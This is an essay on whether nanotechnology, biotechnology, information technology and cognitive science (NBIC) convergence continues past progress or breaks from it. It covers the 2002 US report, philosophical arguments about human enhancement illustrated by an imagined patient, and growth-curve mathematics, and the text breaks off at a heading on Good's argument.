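# Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC): a continuation of past progress or a radical break?

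## The NBIC programme and what the question asks

Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) are four fields of research that a US government programme grouped together in 2001. Its organisers proposed that the fields were merging into a single body of science and technique, a process they called convergence, and that the merger would transform human abilities. The most far-reaching results people expect from these fields are machines far more intelligent than any human, and human lives far longer than any yet lived. People still disagree about whether such results would continue a long technological trajectory or break with it, partly because they mean different things by a break.

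### The four fields

Nanotechnology is engineering at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Bainbridge and Roco (2006), in *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, described this range as about a millionth to a ten-thousandth of the thickness of an American dime. Materials can behave differently at this scale. For example, sufficiently thin layers on a computer chip or magnetic disk have electrical properties that thicker layers of the same substance lack.

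Biotechnology puts living cells and their molecules to practical use, for example by altering a gene or designing an implant from material the body will tolerate. Information technology covers computers, networks and the software that runs on them.

Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember and reason. It combines psychology, linguistics, cultural anthropology, neuroscience and the part of computer science that deals with artificial intelligence. Bainbridge and Roco judged it the least mature of the four fields. They pointed out that sociology and political science were hardly part of it, although many researchers in both study how people form beliefs and pass them on. They treated artificial intelligence, which dominates discussion of these questions today, as one part of cognitive science.

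### The programme

The idea grew out of nanotechnology policy. Mihail Roco chaired the US government's subcommittee on nanoscale science and advised the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist, helped run the NSF's division for information and intelligent systems. In 2000, at the subcommittee's request, the NSF held a conference on what nanotechnology would mean for society. A planning meeting followed at the NSF on 11 May 2001, on the wider subject of how to combine advances in several sciences to raise human capacities.

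The NSF and the Department of Commerce jointly sponsored the workshop, which followed in December 2001. SpaceDaily, a space news site, reported that it too was held at the request of the nanoscale subcommittee. About fifty presentations covered subjects as varied as delayed ageing, sustainable energy, homeland security and connecting people to machines. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke, as did senior managers from IBM, Hewlett Packard and Lucent. NASA and the Department of Energy also sent people.

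Roco and Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which appeared in June 2002. They wrote an overview and supplied twenty predictions and a set of policy recommendations. They printed contributions from scientists, executives, politicians and futurists without ranking them by plausibility, so the report is uneven, with fairly ordinary proposals for medicine and farming alongside speculation about uploading consciousness into computers. The report provoked a critical reply from a European expert group.

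More conferences followed in Los Angeles in 2003, New York in 2004 and Hawaii in 2005, and the organisers grew more confident. Bainbridge and Roco recalled that the question at the first meeting had been whether visionary work on NBIC would have any impact, while at the later ones it was only "how and when?"

"Improving human performance", in the report's title, points to what the literature calls enhancement, which means using technology to raise human abilities above their usual level rather than to treat disease. A drug that restores some memory to a patient with dementia is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement when a healthy student takes it before an exam. The 2002 report covers both uses, but most of its goals concern enhancement, which is why philosophers as well as engineers joined the debate.

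### Material unity at the nanoscale

Specialists in different subjects have always borrowed from one another. Roco and Bainbridge gave "material unity at the nanoscale" as the reason why four very large fields should merge now.

The claim starts from the fact that complex molecules form at scales between 1 and 100 nanometres. The building blocks of living cells are structured at this scale, and a strand of DNA is only a few nanometres wide. The smallest parts of computer chips had recently shrunk into the same range, and Bainbridge and Roco cited transistors 50 nanometres wide. Crucial parts of the nervous system are also this small: the sacs that store chemical messengers in a nerve cell, the gap they cross to reach the next cell, and the pigment molecules in the eye that make vision possible.

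If atoms, cells, circuits and neurons all have their working parts at the same scale, then instruments that can observe and rearrange matter at that scale will be useful to researchers who study any of them. For example, a chemist's method for building particles a few nanometres across can help a physician deliver a drug to a tumour. Bainbridge and Roco even called much of biotechnology a variant of nanotechnology.

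A shared toolkit would make research cheaper and perhaps more collegial, but the acceleration comes from a second part of the mechanism, in which each field supplies what another lacks. Nanotechnology makes chips denser and faster. Faster chips run the simulations and process the measurements that nanotechnologists and biologists need, and their results suggest new materials for chips. Biology can also contribute to computing directly. One team in the programme was designing computer architectures from a close study of how neurons connect in a working mammalian brain.

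In the 2002 report, Roco and Bainbridge listed "fast, broadband interfaces directly between the human brain and machines" among the things to expect. Building one would depend on all four fields. The electrodes must be small enough to pick up individual nerve cells, which is a problem for nanotechnology, and living tissue must tolerate them for years, which is a problem for biotechnology. Computers must sort the signals from thousands of cells as they arrive, and cognitive scientists must work out which pattern of firing means that the person wants to move a hand. A working interface would also record living brains in more detail than before, so cognitive scientists would learn more about what the patterns mean, and engineers could use that knowledge to build a better interface.

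The organisers also made a claim about knowledge, separate from their claim about tools. They thought that science could now follow nature's order, from atoms to molecules to cells to brains to societies, and that research and education could be organised the same way instead of by university department. A person could accept the shared toolkit but doubt this unity of knowledge, because the toolkit needs only some overlap in methods, while the unity requires that an understanding of the small parts carry over to the behaviour of the whole.

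### A steady climb and a watershed

In their 2002 report, Roco and Bainbridge described NBIC convergence as both a continuation of past progress and a radical break. They presented it as the next stage of progress that has been accelerating since the Renaissance, but they also expected a turning point as important as the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. They wrote of a possible golden age in which people would produce far more and live far better, and imagined that humanity might come to resemble a single interconnected brain. Their phrase "a new Renaissance" fits both descriptions, since it implies a rebirth but also refers to a historical precedent.

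In their later volume, Bainbridge and Roco again described the change as both gradual and radical. They wrote that the four fields were merging "step by step, and apparently at an accelerating rate", but on the same page they warned readers not to confuse this with the "mundane growth" of mixed disciplines such as biochemistry or astrophysics, and predicted "a major phase change in the nature of science and technology".

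The two descriptions can be compatible. "Phase change" is a term from physics. Water on a stove, for example, warms gradually before it boils, and a person who uses the phrase may mean that gradual steps will add up to an abrupt result. But neither book specifies which quantity corresponds to temperature or what would count as boiling. Describing NBIC both ways was also useful to officials promoting a research programme, since a long record of progress makes a promise credible and the prospect of a radical change makes it urgent. A reader can find support in the same books for the belief that NBIC continues past progress and for the belief that it breaks with it.

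### Superintelligence and life extension

Most of the workshop's discussion concerned familiar kinds of improvement, such as better sensors, lighter equipment for soldiers and hardier crops. Few people would call these a radical break. Two other possibilities are harder to classify.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. These include scientific work, persuasion, planning and the design of further machines. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, so an enhanced human brain could qualify as well as a computer. The 2002 report was chiefly about raising human abilities, while the later debate has been mostly about machines.

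Life extension means lengthening human life by slowing or repairing ageing. Ageing raises the risk of nearly all the diseases of old age together, so life extension differs from curing them one at a time. It is "radical" when it goes well beyond the longest documented life, that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. The 2002 editors hoped more modestly for bodies "more resistant" to ageing, which could mean ninety healthy years or several hundred.

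These two became the test cases because each extends a familiar line of progress to a limit that people have long treated as fixed. Machines have taken over one mental task after another, starting with arithmetic, but humans remain the most capable general thinkers. Medicine has postponed death for many people, but everyone who escapes other causes of death still grows old. The two cases are also practical choices, because researchers keep long records of computing and mortality against which the argument can be tested, but no comparable statistics on whether humanity is becoming one interconnected brain.

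### Three meanings of "break"

A break in rate is a sudden change of pace. A child who has been growing five or six centimetres a year may grow nine or ten in one year of adolescence. The child is still growing in the same way as before, and life in the household changes little.

A break in kind is the arrival of a new sort of thing. When a hotel replaces its metal keys with plastic cards, guests come and go as before, but an object that works by its shape has given way to one that works by a code, which the front desk can cancel at checkout.

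A break in consequences is a sudden change in how people live. Suppose a tenant's rent goes up by the same amount every January. One January it exceeds what the tenant can pay, and the family moves to another town. The family's life changes suddenly, even though neither the pace of the rent increases nor their nature has changed.

"Accelerating" is ambiguous as a description of the rate of progress. A quantity that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years and is roughly a thousand times larger after a century. The amount added each year keeps rising, so in ordinary speech the growth accelerates, but the percentage growth is the same every year and no year marks a break. There would be a break in rate if the doubling time fell, say from ten years to one. Roco and Bainbridge described progress as accelerating since the Renaissance, and such progress could therefore continue indefinitely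 without a break in rate.

Technologies often break with the past in one sense but not another, or in different senses decades apart. The digital camera that a Kodak engineer built in 1975 was a break in kind, because it used an electronic sensor instead of chemical film. Picture quality then improved gradually for many years, while most people kept buying film. The consequences came quickly in the 2000s, when film sales collapsed, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Digital photography therefore broke with the past in either 1975 or the 2000s, depending on which kind of break is meant.

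In the test cases too, one sort of break can occur without another. AI systems might improve smoothly for decades and pass the best human experts in everything without any break in rate. People could still disagree over whether the result was a better tool or a new kind of actor. Medicine might lengthen old people's lives by the same few months every year until pensions and inheritance no longer worked as intended. Or a drug might reverse ageing, which would be a break in kind, but at first add only a year or two to anyone's life.

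### The two views

Proponents of the continuity view hold that superintelligence and life extension would continue an existing technological or evolutionary trajectory. They argue that people have always made tools that change what they can do, and that each generation of tools develops from the last through the same slow process of research, investment and adoption. On this view, superintelligence would result from decades of improvements in chips and programs, and longer lives would come from the medicine that already postpones death. Some proponents also regard technology as a continuation of evolution, so that even a deliberate change to human nature would be part of the trajectory. Proponents of continuity can still expect large effects, because gradual changes can accumulate.

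Proponents of the break view hold that these two achievements would depart sharply from everything before them. They argue that earlier tools, whatever else they changed, still left humans to do the inventing and did not stop human bodies from ageing. A superintelligence could take over the inventing, so the process that produced all earlier progress would no longer be a human one. Radical life extension would slow or stop the replacement of one generation by the next, on which families, careers and governments all depend. Proponents of this view can accept that every step towards these achievements was gradual.

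Whether people see NBIC convergence as a continuation or a radical break does not depend on whether they welcome or fear it. Roco and Bainbridge expected a watershed and looked forward to it. Some critics consider convergence only the latest form of an old wish to escape the human condition, but still expect catastrophe from it.

The camps differ most over how far the past is a guide to the future. If the continuity view is right, it makes sense to approach superintelligence or a 150-year life by extending existing trends and adapting the institutions that coped with earlier inventions. Defenders of the break view reply that those trends come from a world in which humans did all the thinking and died within the usual human lifespan, and that forecasts for a world without those conditions need a different basis.

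## Is enhancement a new kind of act or an old one? The philosophical arguments

Statistics would show a break in the rate of progress but might not show a break in kind, because people first have to decide what counts as the same kind of thing. Philosophers have disagreed about that ever since the 2002 report appeared. An imaginary patient, Ruth, illustrates the disagreement. She gets glasses at ten. At sixty, after going deaf, she gets a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve with electricity. At seventy-five she gets a memory implant, which restores what she has begun to forget and later holds far more than she could ever have remembered. At ninety she pays a company to scan her brain and run it as software. Almost everybody finds the glasses ordinary and the last step extraordinary. Philosophers disagree about whether the interventions change in kind along the way,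 and if so where.

### The blind person's stick

The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Reinventing Ourselves* (2007) that enhancement continues an old practice, because human beings have always absorbed tools into their bodies and minds. He had called humans "natural-born cyborgs" in a 2003 book.

Someone using a blind person's stick for the first time feels the handle press against the palm. With practice, they stop noticing the handle and feel the kerb at the tip of the stick instead. Clark describes the result as a new agent-world circuit, in which the person's movements change what the senses receive and those changes guide the next movement.

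The circuit depends on the user's control. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues fitted grids of blunt nails to the backs of blind volunteers, and a head-mounted camera determined which nails pressed on the skin. At first the wearers felt only a tingle. After walking about and eating meals with the device on, they began to report objects looming towards them, and they ducked when someone threw a ball at their heads. Wearers seem to learn to see this way only if they move the camera themselves. Once they had learned, they could switch to a hand-held camera and see just as sharply, and they never mistook an itch under the grid for something they saw.

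Neuroscientists have found physical traces of the absorption. The brain keeps a body schema, an unconscious record of where the body ends and what it can reach. In one series of experiments, Japanese macaques learned to pull in food with a rake while researchers recorded from neurons that respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. After five minutes, some of those neurons were responding to objects anywhere along the rake. Merely holding the rake did not produce the change. In 2003, Jose Carmena and colleagues implanted 320 electrodes in a monkey's brain, and the animal learned to move a cursor by neural activity alone. When the researchers routed its commands through a robot arm that it could not see, its performance fell sharply. It needed two days of practice to recover because its brain had to adjust to the arm's lag of 60 to 90 milliseconds.

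A sceptic can object that all this describes the same user with a new tool. In response, Clark imagines a creature that works out the rake's length each time and calculates how far it can now reach, fast enough to match a human expert. For Clark, this creature only uses the rake, while the macaque has truly incorporated it, because the macaque's brain already treats food within the rake's range as near, without any calculation.

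Clark makes a similar argument about minds, using an experiment in which Dana Ballard and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People looked at the pattern once for a block's colour and again for its position, fetching each fact only when they needed it. Clark infers that the brain can treat the outside world as part of its memory, and that a notebook or laptop may become part of a mind much as a rake becomes part of an arm. He concedes that the story is "murkier by far" for minds, since it is hard to know which neural change would count as evidence, but he still concludes that there is "simply nothing new about human enhancement".

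The evidence about bodies is good, but extending it to minds relies on an analogy. Even if the analogy holds, the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that the capacity to absorb tools is old, but what it absorbs can still be new, just as a hand that evolved to grip branches can grip a pistol. Clark also makes successful integration depend on sensing and acting under intentional control. Ruth's glasses meet that condition, but a superintelligent machine that pursued its own plans would not, because nobody would be absorbing it. His argument therefore covers the enhancement of human beings but not independent artificial minds.

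### Engineering "of" and engineering "for"

The European expert group that responded to the 2002 report drew a boundary where Clark saw none, accepting engineering "for" the mind and body but rejecting engineering "of" them. On this view, live subtitles would help Ruth after she goes deaf without changing her, while a device that rewired her hearing would change her. George Khushf, the philosopher who edited the journal issue containing Clark's paper, examined this boundary in his closing essay, *Open Questions in the Ethics of Convergence* (2007). He pointed out that it presupposes a fixed human nature, a sort of hardware that technology should serve but not alter.

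The rake experiments are a problem for that picture, because five minutes with an ordinary hand-held tool altered the animal's neurons. Read strictly, the rule against engineering "of" the brain would forbid teaching anyone to use a rake or to read. The project the group held up as a model, the Artificial Hand Project at Lund University in Sweden, raises a similar problem. Its researchers wanted to control a prosthetic hand through electrodes in the muscles or microchips in the nervous system. Most people would call that admirable medicine, but it is hard to describe a chip in the nervous system as leaving the hardware alone. Khushf also questioned whether such work would stay medical, since some leading researchers on brain-machine interfaces plainly had other uses in mind and European scientists had told him of their own radical ambitions.

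The distinction therefore fails as a line between the inside and the outside of a person. Part of it is arguably still useful, because Clark defines an interface as a point where one component can be detached and another can take its place. Ruth can take off her glasses. She can unclip the outer half of a cochlear implant, but only a surgeon can remove the electrodes. Nobody can reverse a change to an embryo's genes once the child has grown up. How easily a person can undo a change is a matter of degree, so it cannot by itself mark a break in kind, but it does separate many of the cases that worried the Europeans from many that did not.

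### The exchange of 2007

The same issue of the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* published papers by three people who disagreed about what kind of event convergence was. William Sims Bainbridge, co-editor of the 2002 report, argued in *Converging technologies and human destiny* (2007) that secularisation and falling birth rates had undermined the old basis of ethics in the industrial nations, and that unified science would have to supply a new one. He foresaw either a retreat into rival fundamentalisms or a transcendence of the traditional human condition. He thought it acceptable to redesign human instincts because they had evolved for surroundings that had largely disappeared. He ended by suggesting that the new civilisation should become interstellar.

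This states the break view as a hope. In a later essay, *Identity Expansion and Transcendence* (2014), Bainbridge located the break more exactly, arguing that since the first chipped stone technology had extended what people could do, and that developments such as artificial intelligence were now extending who they were. Bainbridge was also pessimistic about progress there. He noted that rocket engineers were already using the most energetic practical propellants in 1961, and that nothing in nature guarantees that further discoveries will be possible. One of the programme's founders, he saw convergence as a vigorous attempt to sustain progress that he did not believe would continue by itself.

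The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who had drafted the European group's report, rejected the idea of a single path of technical progress. *Knots and Strands* (Nordmann, 2007) dismisses it as "folk historiography", of the sort people produce when they extrapolate a trend in computer chips, and traces the American programme to the belief that technology carries human evolution forward. Nordmann argued that new technologies arise from technical capability, social conditions and what a culture decides to do with them, all interacting. He saw NBIC as neither the extension of a single line of progress nor a revolution.

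Nordmann also criticized the picture of nature as an engineer that assembles organisms from atoms. He called it thin and ahistorical because it allows anything the laws of physics allow, and those laws hold whether or not humans survive. An ecologist sees nature as a particular history that produced a biosphere humans happen to fit. Nordmann proposed separating the different meanings combined in promoters' claims. When promoters call nanomedicine "efficient", for example, doctors think of treatment tailored to a patient, scientists of an intervention aimed at the cell, and officials of lower costs. Tailored treatment may well cost more, and the public can debate that only after someone has separated these meanings.

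Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who had sat on the European group, thought convergence expressed an old dream but still feared it. Hannah Arendt had written in 1958 of a future human being who rebels against existence as something given. She wrote this before genetic engineering, and a year before the physicist Richard Feynman gave the lecture that many people treat as the origin of nanotechnology. Dupuy did see one new element, the view of death as a problem for science to remove. He argued that this view was very recent, and that earlier cultures had instead given people ways to make sense of death.

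Dupuy overstates this. Chinese emperors sent for elixirs of immortality, and in the 1620s Francis Bacon put prolonging life first on a list of goals for science. Dupuy's other worry is harder to answer. People who try to redesign the human mind have to treat it as a mechanism, so they raise themselves to makers while lowering themselves to material. They also cannot settle the matter by weighing benefits against harms, because the technology would change the values they use to weigh them.

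Khushf called Nordmann's words the most dangerous in the issue because they were "too reasonable". He agreed that most NBIC projects would turn out to be as ordinary as Nordmann expected, but he feared that ethicists had lost the habit of asking about the whole. A committee that reviews each device separately may approve every one correctly and still overlook their combined effect. Something similar had already happened in genetics. In the 1960s and early 1970s, scientists, philosophers and theologians such as Paul Ramsey argued over what the new science meant for humanity. By 1991 the bioethicist Eric Juengst regarded those debates as romantic and welcomed a more precise stage, in which specialists took separate questions such as genetic privacy one at a time.

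### Is the project new?

The organisers of the programme had claimed that it was new and that its prospects were extraordinarily good. In *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), the ethicist Bert Gordijn set out to test the first claim separately from the second. The separation matters because enthusiasm for one claim easily leads to belief in the other, even though a project's novelty doesn't determine whether it will succeed.

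The programme's aims are not new. In *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies*, the sociologist Steve Fuller (2009) found that the agenda was more explicit than before but that its inspiration was old. He quoted a statement that Warren Weaver wrote for the Rockefeller Foundation in 1934, which asked whether genetics could become good enough to breed "superior men", whether psychology could become a tool for everyday use, and whether science could make human behaviour rational. Apart from its dated enthusiasm for glands and vitamins, the statement could have been written in 2002. The foundation's money later helped create molecular biology. Khushf likewise traced the promise of control over human evolution to the early days of genetic engineering.

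The means are also less new than they sound. Fuller cites the science writer Philip Ball, who was dismayed to hear people at a London seminar in 2003 describe manipulating matter at the atomic scale as unprecedented, when chemists had been doing it for two centuries. Fuller observes that the advances are only incremental within chemistry, but the organisers hoped they would revolutionise other fields.

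None of this shows that enhancement itself is an old kind of act. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years and had already built kites and balloons, but the first powered aeroplane, in 1903, was still a new kind of machine. The age of the wish for enhancement counts against the programme's publicity, but it matters much less to the question of what would happen if the wish came true.

### The argument from small steps

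Much of the philosophical case for continuity relies on an argument that people more often assume than write out. In premises, it runs like this:

1. People rightly accept many practices that raise human abilities, such as schooling and glasses.
2. A chain of techniques leads from those practices to the most radical enhancements, and each link differs only slightly from the one before it.
3. If a practice is acceptable, so is any practice that differs from it only slightly.
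4. Therefore the most radical enhancements are acceptable.

The first premise is easy to support if enhancement is defined broadly. In 2007 Sarah Chan and John Harris defined it as any intervention that increases people's general capabilities for flourishing, a definition that *The Case for Enhancing People*, in The New Atlantis, cites with approval. Primary schooling is an enhancement by that definition. Philosophers have had trouble separating enhancement from therapy, which supports the second premise. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) calls the line notoriously difficult to draw and suggests that some healthcare, perhaps including vaccination and the contraceptive pill, may be neither therapy nor enhancement.

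The third premise is the weak one. It has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps: one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand is a heap. The conclusion is clearly false, even though nobody can name the grain that makes the difference. Many small steps can therefore add up to a difference in kind, and the lack of a sharp line between neighbouring enhancements does not show that the first and last in the chain are the same in kind.

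The argument also works in reverse. A critic who finds the uploaded Ruth abhorrent can start there, move by equally small steps back to her glasses, and condemn those too. Choosing which end to start from therefore requires a reason other than the smallness of the steps.

The argument also wrongly infers that enhancement is acceptable because it is the same kind of act as older practices. Breeding people for desirable traits is an old idea, but its age doesn't make it acceptable. Patients were right to welcome anaesthesia in the 1840s, when it was a new kind of practice. Still, the puzzle about heaps shows only that small changes could add up to a difference in kind. A critic who thinks enhancement does differ in kind has to say what accumulates to make it different.

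### Agar's two sizes of enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013). Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels within or near what humans can now reach, while radical enhancement raises them far beyond that. Agar favours the first and opposes the second because he thinks the value of many experiences and achievements depends on the kind of creature that has them. For example, running a marathon in a little over two hours is a great achievement for a human, but it would not be for a being that could cover the distance in ten minutes.

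On this view, successive enhancements move people further from the things they now care about. Agar calls a change transformative when it gives people reason to re-evaluate a wide range of their experiences, beliefs and achievements. He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace the townspeople with duplicates who keep their memories and are quite content. The townspeople have good reason to run even though they can predict that contentment. So if Ruth at eighty, with the memory of a library, said that she was very happy but no longer saw the point of her old friends, her happiness would not show that she had chosen well at seventy-five.

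The first of at least three problems with this is that "what human beings can now reach" is a moving standard. If each generation enhanced its children moderately by the standards of its own day, then after twenty generations the descendants could be radically different from anyone alive now, though nobody had ever crossed Agar's line. If that outcome is bad, the line failed to prevent it, and if it is fine, the problem was the speed of change within one life, not the size of the change.

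No single number measures how radical a change is. Philosophers have imagined a drug that keeps people youthful until they die at 120. Judged by lifespan alone, the drug's effect is moderate, since Jeanne Calment lived longer than that. But a society without old age would differ from today's far more than one in which people spent five extra years in nursing homes.

Growing up also looks like a transformative change, yet adults rarely mourn their lost passion for toy trains. Agar could answer that children join adults who can already vouch for adult life, whereas nobody can yet vouch for the radically enhanced life. This answer, which seems right to many readers, makes the difference depend on having predecessors, which the first people to take any new step lack.

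A weaker form of Agar's distinction survives these objections. It defines the break in kind as a change in what a person is able to value, and it can hold even if the boundary is blurred, but it does not establish how much enhancement is too much.

### The reversal test

Some critics oppose even moderate enhancement. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, described a range of positions from transhumanism, whose supporters want enhancement to be widely available, to bioconservatism. A year later he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test of whether people resist enhancement for good reasons or out of a bias towards the status quo.

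Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to any quantity that could go up or down, such as intelligence. A critic who thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad on the whole must also consider lowering it. Hardly anyone favours that, so the critic must believe that the present level is at or near the best possible one. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and they place the burden of explaining it on the critic. A critic can sometimes meet this burden, because the present level may reflect an evolutionary trade-off, for example between the size of a baby's head and the danger of birth, or because the disruption of changing it may outweigh the benefit.

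To address worries about upheaval, they added a second thought experiment. A chemical that slightly damages the brain gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, everyone will become a little cleverer than before the accident. Should people damage their brains again to stay as they are? Most would say no, but they would then have difficulty explaining why they would have refused the same gain at the start.

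The test works against people who reject every improvement. It is much weaker against Agar, because the gains in the story are small and a town of slightly cleverer people is still well within the human range. He can also argue that the present range is special because people formed their attachments within it. Bostrom and Ord could call that another form of the bias, and the dispute would then be about whether a person's existing attachments carry any authority. The test concerns whether a change would be good, so an improvement that passes it may still be something new.

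### Blurred categories

Some defenders of the break view see a conceptual break because converging technologies produce things that fit neither side of the distinctions people use to sort the world, such as human and machine, living and lifeless, or treatment and design. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Daniel McIntosh (2010) bases this claim on scale, writing that living and nonliving systems become indistinguishable at a nanometre. He adds that rival theories of politics, from realism to Marxism, all assume that everyone shares one human nature. That assumption would be false if people split into several forms with different abilities.

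The point about scale proves little, because things that look alike atom by atom, such as a cat and a teacup, can still be easy to tell apart. People have also revised their categories before. After ventilators began keeping hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, a Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that doctors diagnose death by the brain. The definition changed and hospitals adapted, but the distinction between the living and the dead survived. McIntosh's political point is stronger, because laws and constitutions rest on a rough equality of human abilities. If enhancement ended that equality, redefining a word would not restore it.

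### Design in place of selection

Human beings evolved by natural selection, which has no foresight: mutations arose by chance, and those that helped their bearers leave descendants spread. McIntosh writes that NBIC opens the prospect of "evolution-through-design", and Bainbridge, who is ready to redesign human instincts, assumes the same prospect. Replacing natural selection with deliberate design seems as strong a candidate as any for a break in kind.

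Farmers have directed the evolution of wheat and dogs for thousands of years, so deliberate selection is not new. But breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas a genetic engineer can write it or copy it from an unrelated species. The engineer can also work through intermediate versions that would have died in the wild. The process is different in these respects, although the way living things pass on information has also changed before in evolutionary history.

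Design changes where variation comes from, but much of the selection remains. McIntosh points out that although the designs will not be random, different types will still compete, and competition leads to outcomes that none of the designers expected. If parents all ordered taller children, for example, the whole generation would be taller and nobody would stand out.

Deliberate design may keep descendants closer to the present than blind selection would, because designers tend to want more of what they already value. McIntosh imagines a team of proto-humans planning their own next step. They would probably have asked to be larger, stronger or better at climbing, and would not have thought of language.

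Enhancement is most clearly new in the moral questions it raises. A child who inherits a short temper by chance has nobody to blame, but a child whose parents chose it from a clinic's list can demand to know why. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom McIntosh quotes, thought that such interventions raise moral questions "of an altogether different kind". The usual reply is that parents already shape children through upbringing and school, but children can resist an upbringing while it is going on, and they cannot argue with a decision made before they existed. Design therefore has a real claim to be a new kind of act, but only when some people design others. The argument does not apply to Ruth, who chose each of her devices herself.

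### Ruth's four devices

Her glasses raise no problem under any of these views, because they correct a fault, she takes them off at night, and they give her no more than ordinary human sight. They also illustrate the body schema in a small way, since a new pair can make the floor seem to tilt for a few days until the brain adjusts.

In a cochlear implant, a processor behind the ear turns sound into electrical pulses, which electrodes in the inner ear pass to the nerve, bypassing the damaged cells. Voices sound robotic to many adults at first, and speech becomes natural only after months of practice. This is a strong example of the brain recalibrating itself, as Clark describes. The device breaks the European rule about engineering "of" the body, but almost no doctor objects. Some Deaf people do, because they don't see deafness as a defect, which shows how far the line between therapy and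 enhancement depends on what people regard as normal. As technology, the implant is a break in kind, like a hotel's key card. For Ruth it is a moderate change, though a later model that let her hear bats would bring her closer to Agar's border.

Memory implants exist only in early form. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that they had improved recall in epilepsy patients by about a third. They stimulated the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories, using patterns based on the patients' own brain activity. If Ruth's implant only restores her to what she was at fifty, it differs from the cochlear implant mainly in its location. She will not understand how it works, but Clark observes that people do not understand most of what happens in their own brains either, and nobody thinks they lack self-control as a result.

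His comparison leaves out the manufacturer, which can read the implant's contents, change its software overnight or go out of business. Ruth's own hippocampus doesn't depend on a company, so the implant puts her in a new relation to one, even before it makes her any cleverer than other people. Clark does warn of coercion and says that merging with machines is neither good nor bad in itself. If the implant later lets her recall as much as a library holds, she will also cross into what Agar calls radical enhancement, though not on any particular day.

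The uploaded mind differs from the first three devices because it can be copied. Nobody has yet run a human brain as software, though contributors to the 2002 report discussed the idea cheerfully. *Carried Away with Convergence* (*The New Atlantis*, 2003) mocked them for it and quoted a question that one of them, Warren Robinett, had briefly paused to ask: "What is it that makes you you?" With the first three devices, the question is easy to answer because there is one Ruth, in one body, before and after. But if the company runs the scan of her brain twice, two minds will each remember being ten and getting glasses, and both will have an equal claim to her flat.

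Defenders of continuity can try to fill the gap with more small steps. Surgeons might replace her neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so that no single operation could plausibly be the one that killed her. This repeats the argument about heaps and has the same weakness. Even if the argument succeeded, the resulting mind could be copied, unlike her original one.

Dupuy retold a story about the Viennese psychiatrist Viktor Frankl and a man whose wife died within months of their reunion, after they had survived separate concentration camps. Frankl asked the widower whether he would want an exact copy of her, with all her memories and all their jokes, if God gave Frankl the power to make one. The man thought about it and said no. Bainbridge, by contrast, recommends in his 2014 essay a kind of cybernetic immortality in which living people operate avatars of the dead. The widower's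 refusal does not prove that an uploaded Ruth would be somebody else. But her own family could reasonably disagree about whether she was the same woman, a question that new glasses do not raise.

A treatment that slowed Ruth's ageing would not raise this puzzle, because there would still be only one of her. At 150 she would be radically enhanced by Agar's definition, and she might have outlived much of what she once cared about.

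## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden change: the mathematical models

Whether the rate of progress breaks is a question about numbers, unlike whether Ruth's implants are a new kind of thing, which depends on how people classify things. Mathematics can at least show that a process can follow the same rule every day, without any jumps, and still end in a very sudden change if its growth feeds back on itself strongly enough.

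### Two growth curves

Take a quantity x that grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest:

dx/dt = g·x

Here dx/dt is how fast x is growing at a given moment, and g is the growth rate. This is exponential growth and, like the 7 per cent growth described earlier, it has no special date. If g is 3 per cent a year, x doubles about every 23 years.

Now let the growth rate itself rise with x:

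dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

The growth rate is now a·x^b, where a is a constant and b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If b is zero, this is the exponential again. If b is above zero the growth is hyperbolic, and x heads for infinity at a finite date, T:

T = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

In this formula x0 is the starting size, so a·x0^b is the growth rate at the start. If that rate is again 3 per cent, T is about 33 years away (1/0.03) when b = 1 and about 67 years away when b = 0.5.

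When b = 1, each doubling of x also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and infinitely many fit into 33 years. After ten doublings, x is about a thousand times its original size, and only 12 days of the 33 years remain.

This is hard to foresee from the early part of the curve. After ten years the hyperbolic quantity has grown by 43 per cent and the exponential one by 35 per cent, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After 30 years the hyperbolic quantity is 10 times its starting value and the exponential one 2.5 times. After 33 years they are 100 times and 2.7 times their starting values. The hyperbolic curve can correctly be described as a continuation of past progress, because one equation holds throughout, or as a radical break, because of the growth in the last three years.

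No real quantity becomes infinite, but in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the acceleration of technology and expected "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord instead treats T as a date before which something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, must take over. The hyperbola can still be a good description until then. It may fit for only a few years and yet cover an enormous range of x, because so much of the growth happens in those years.

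### Good's argument

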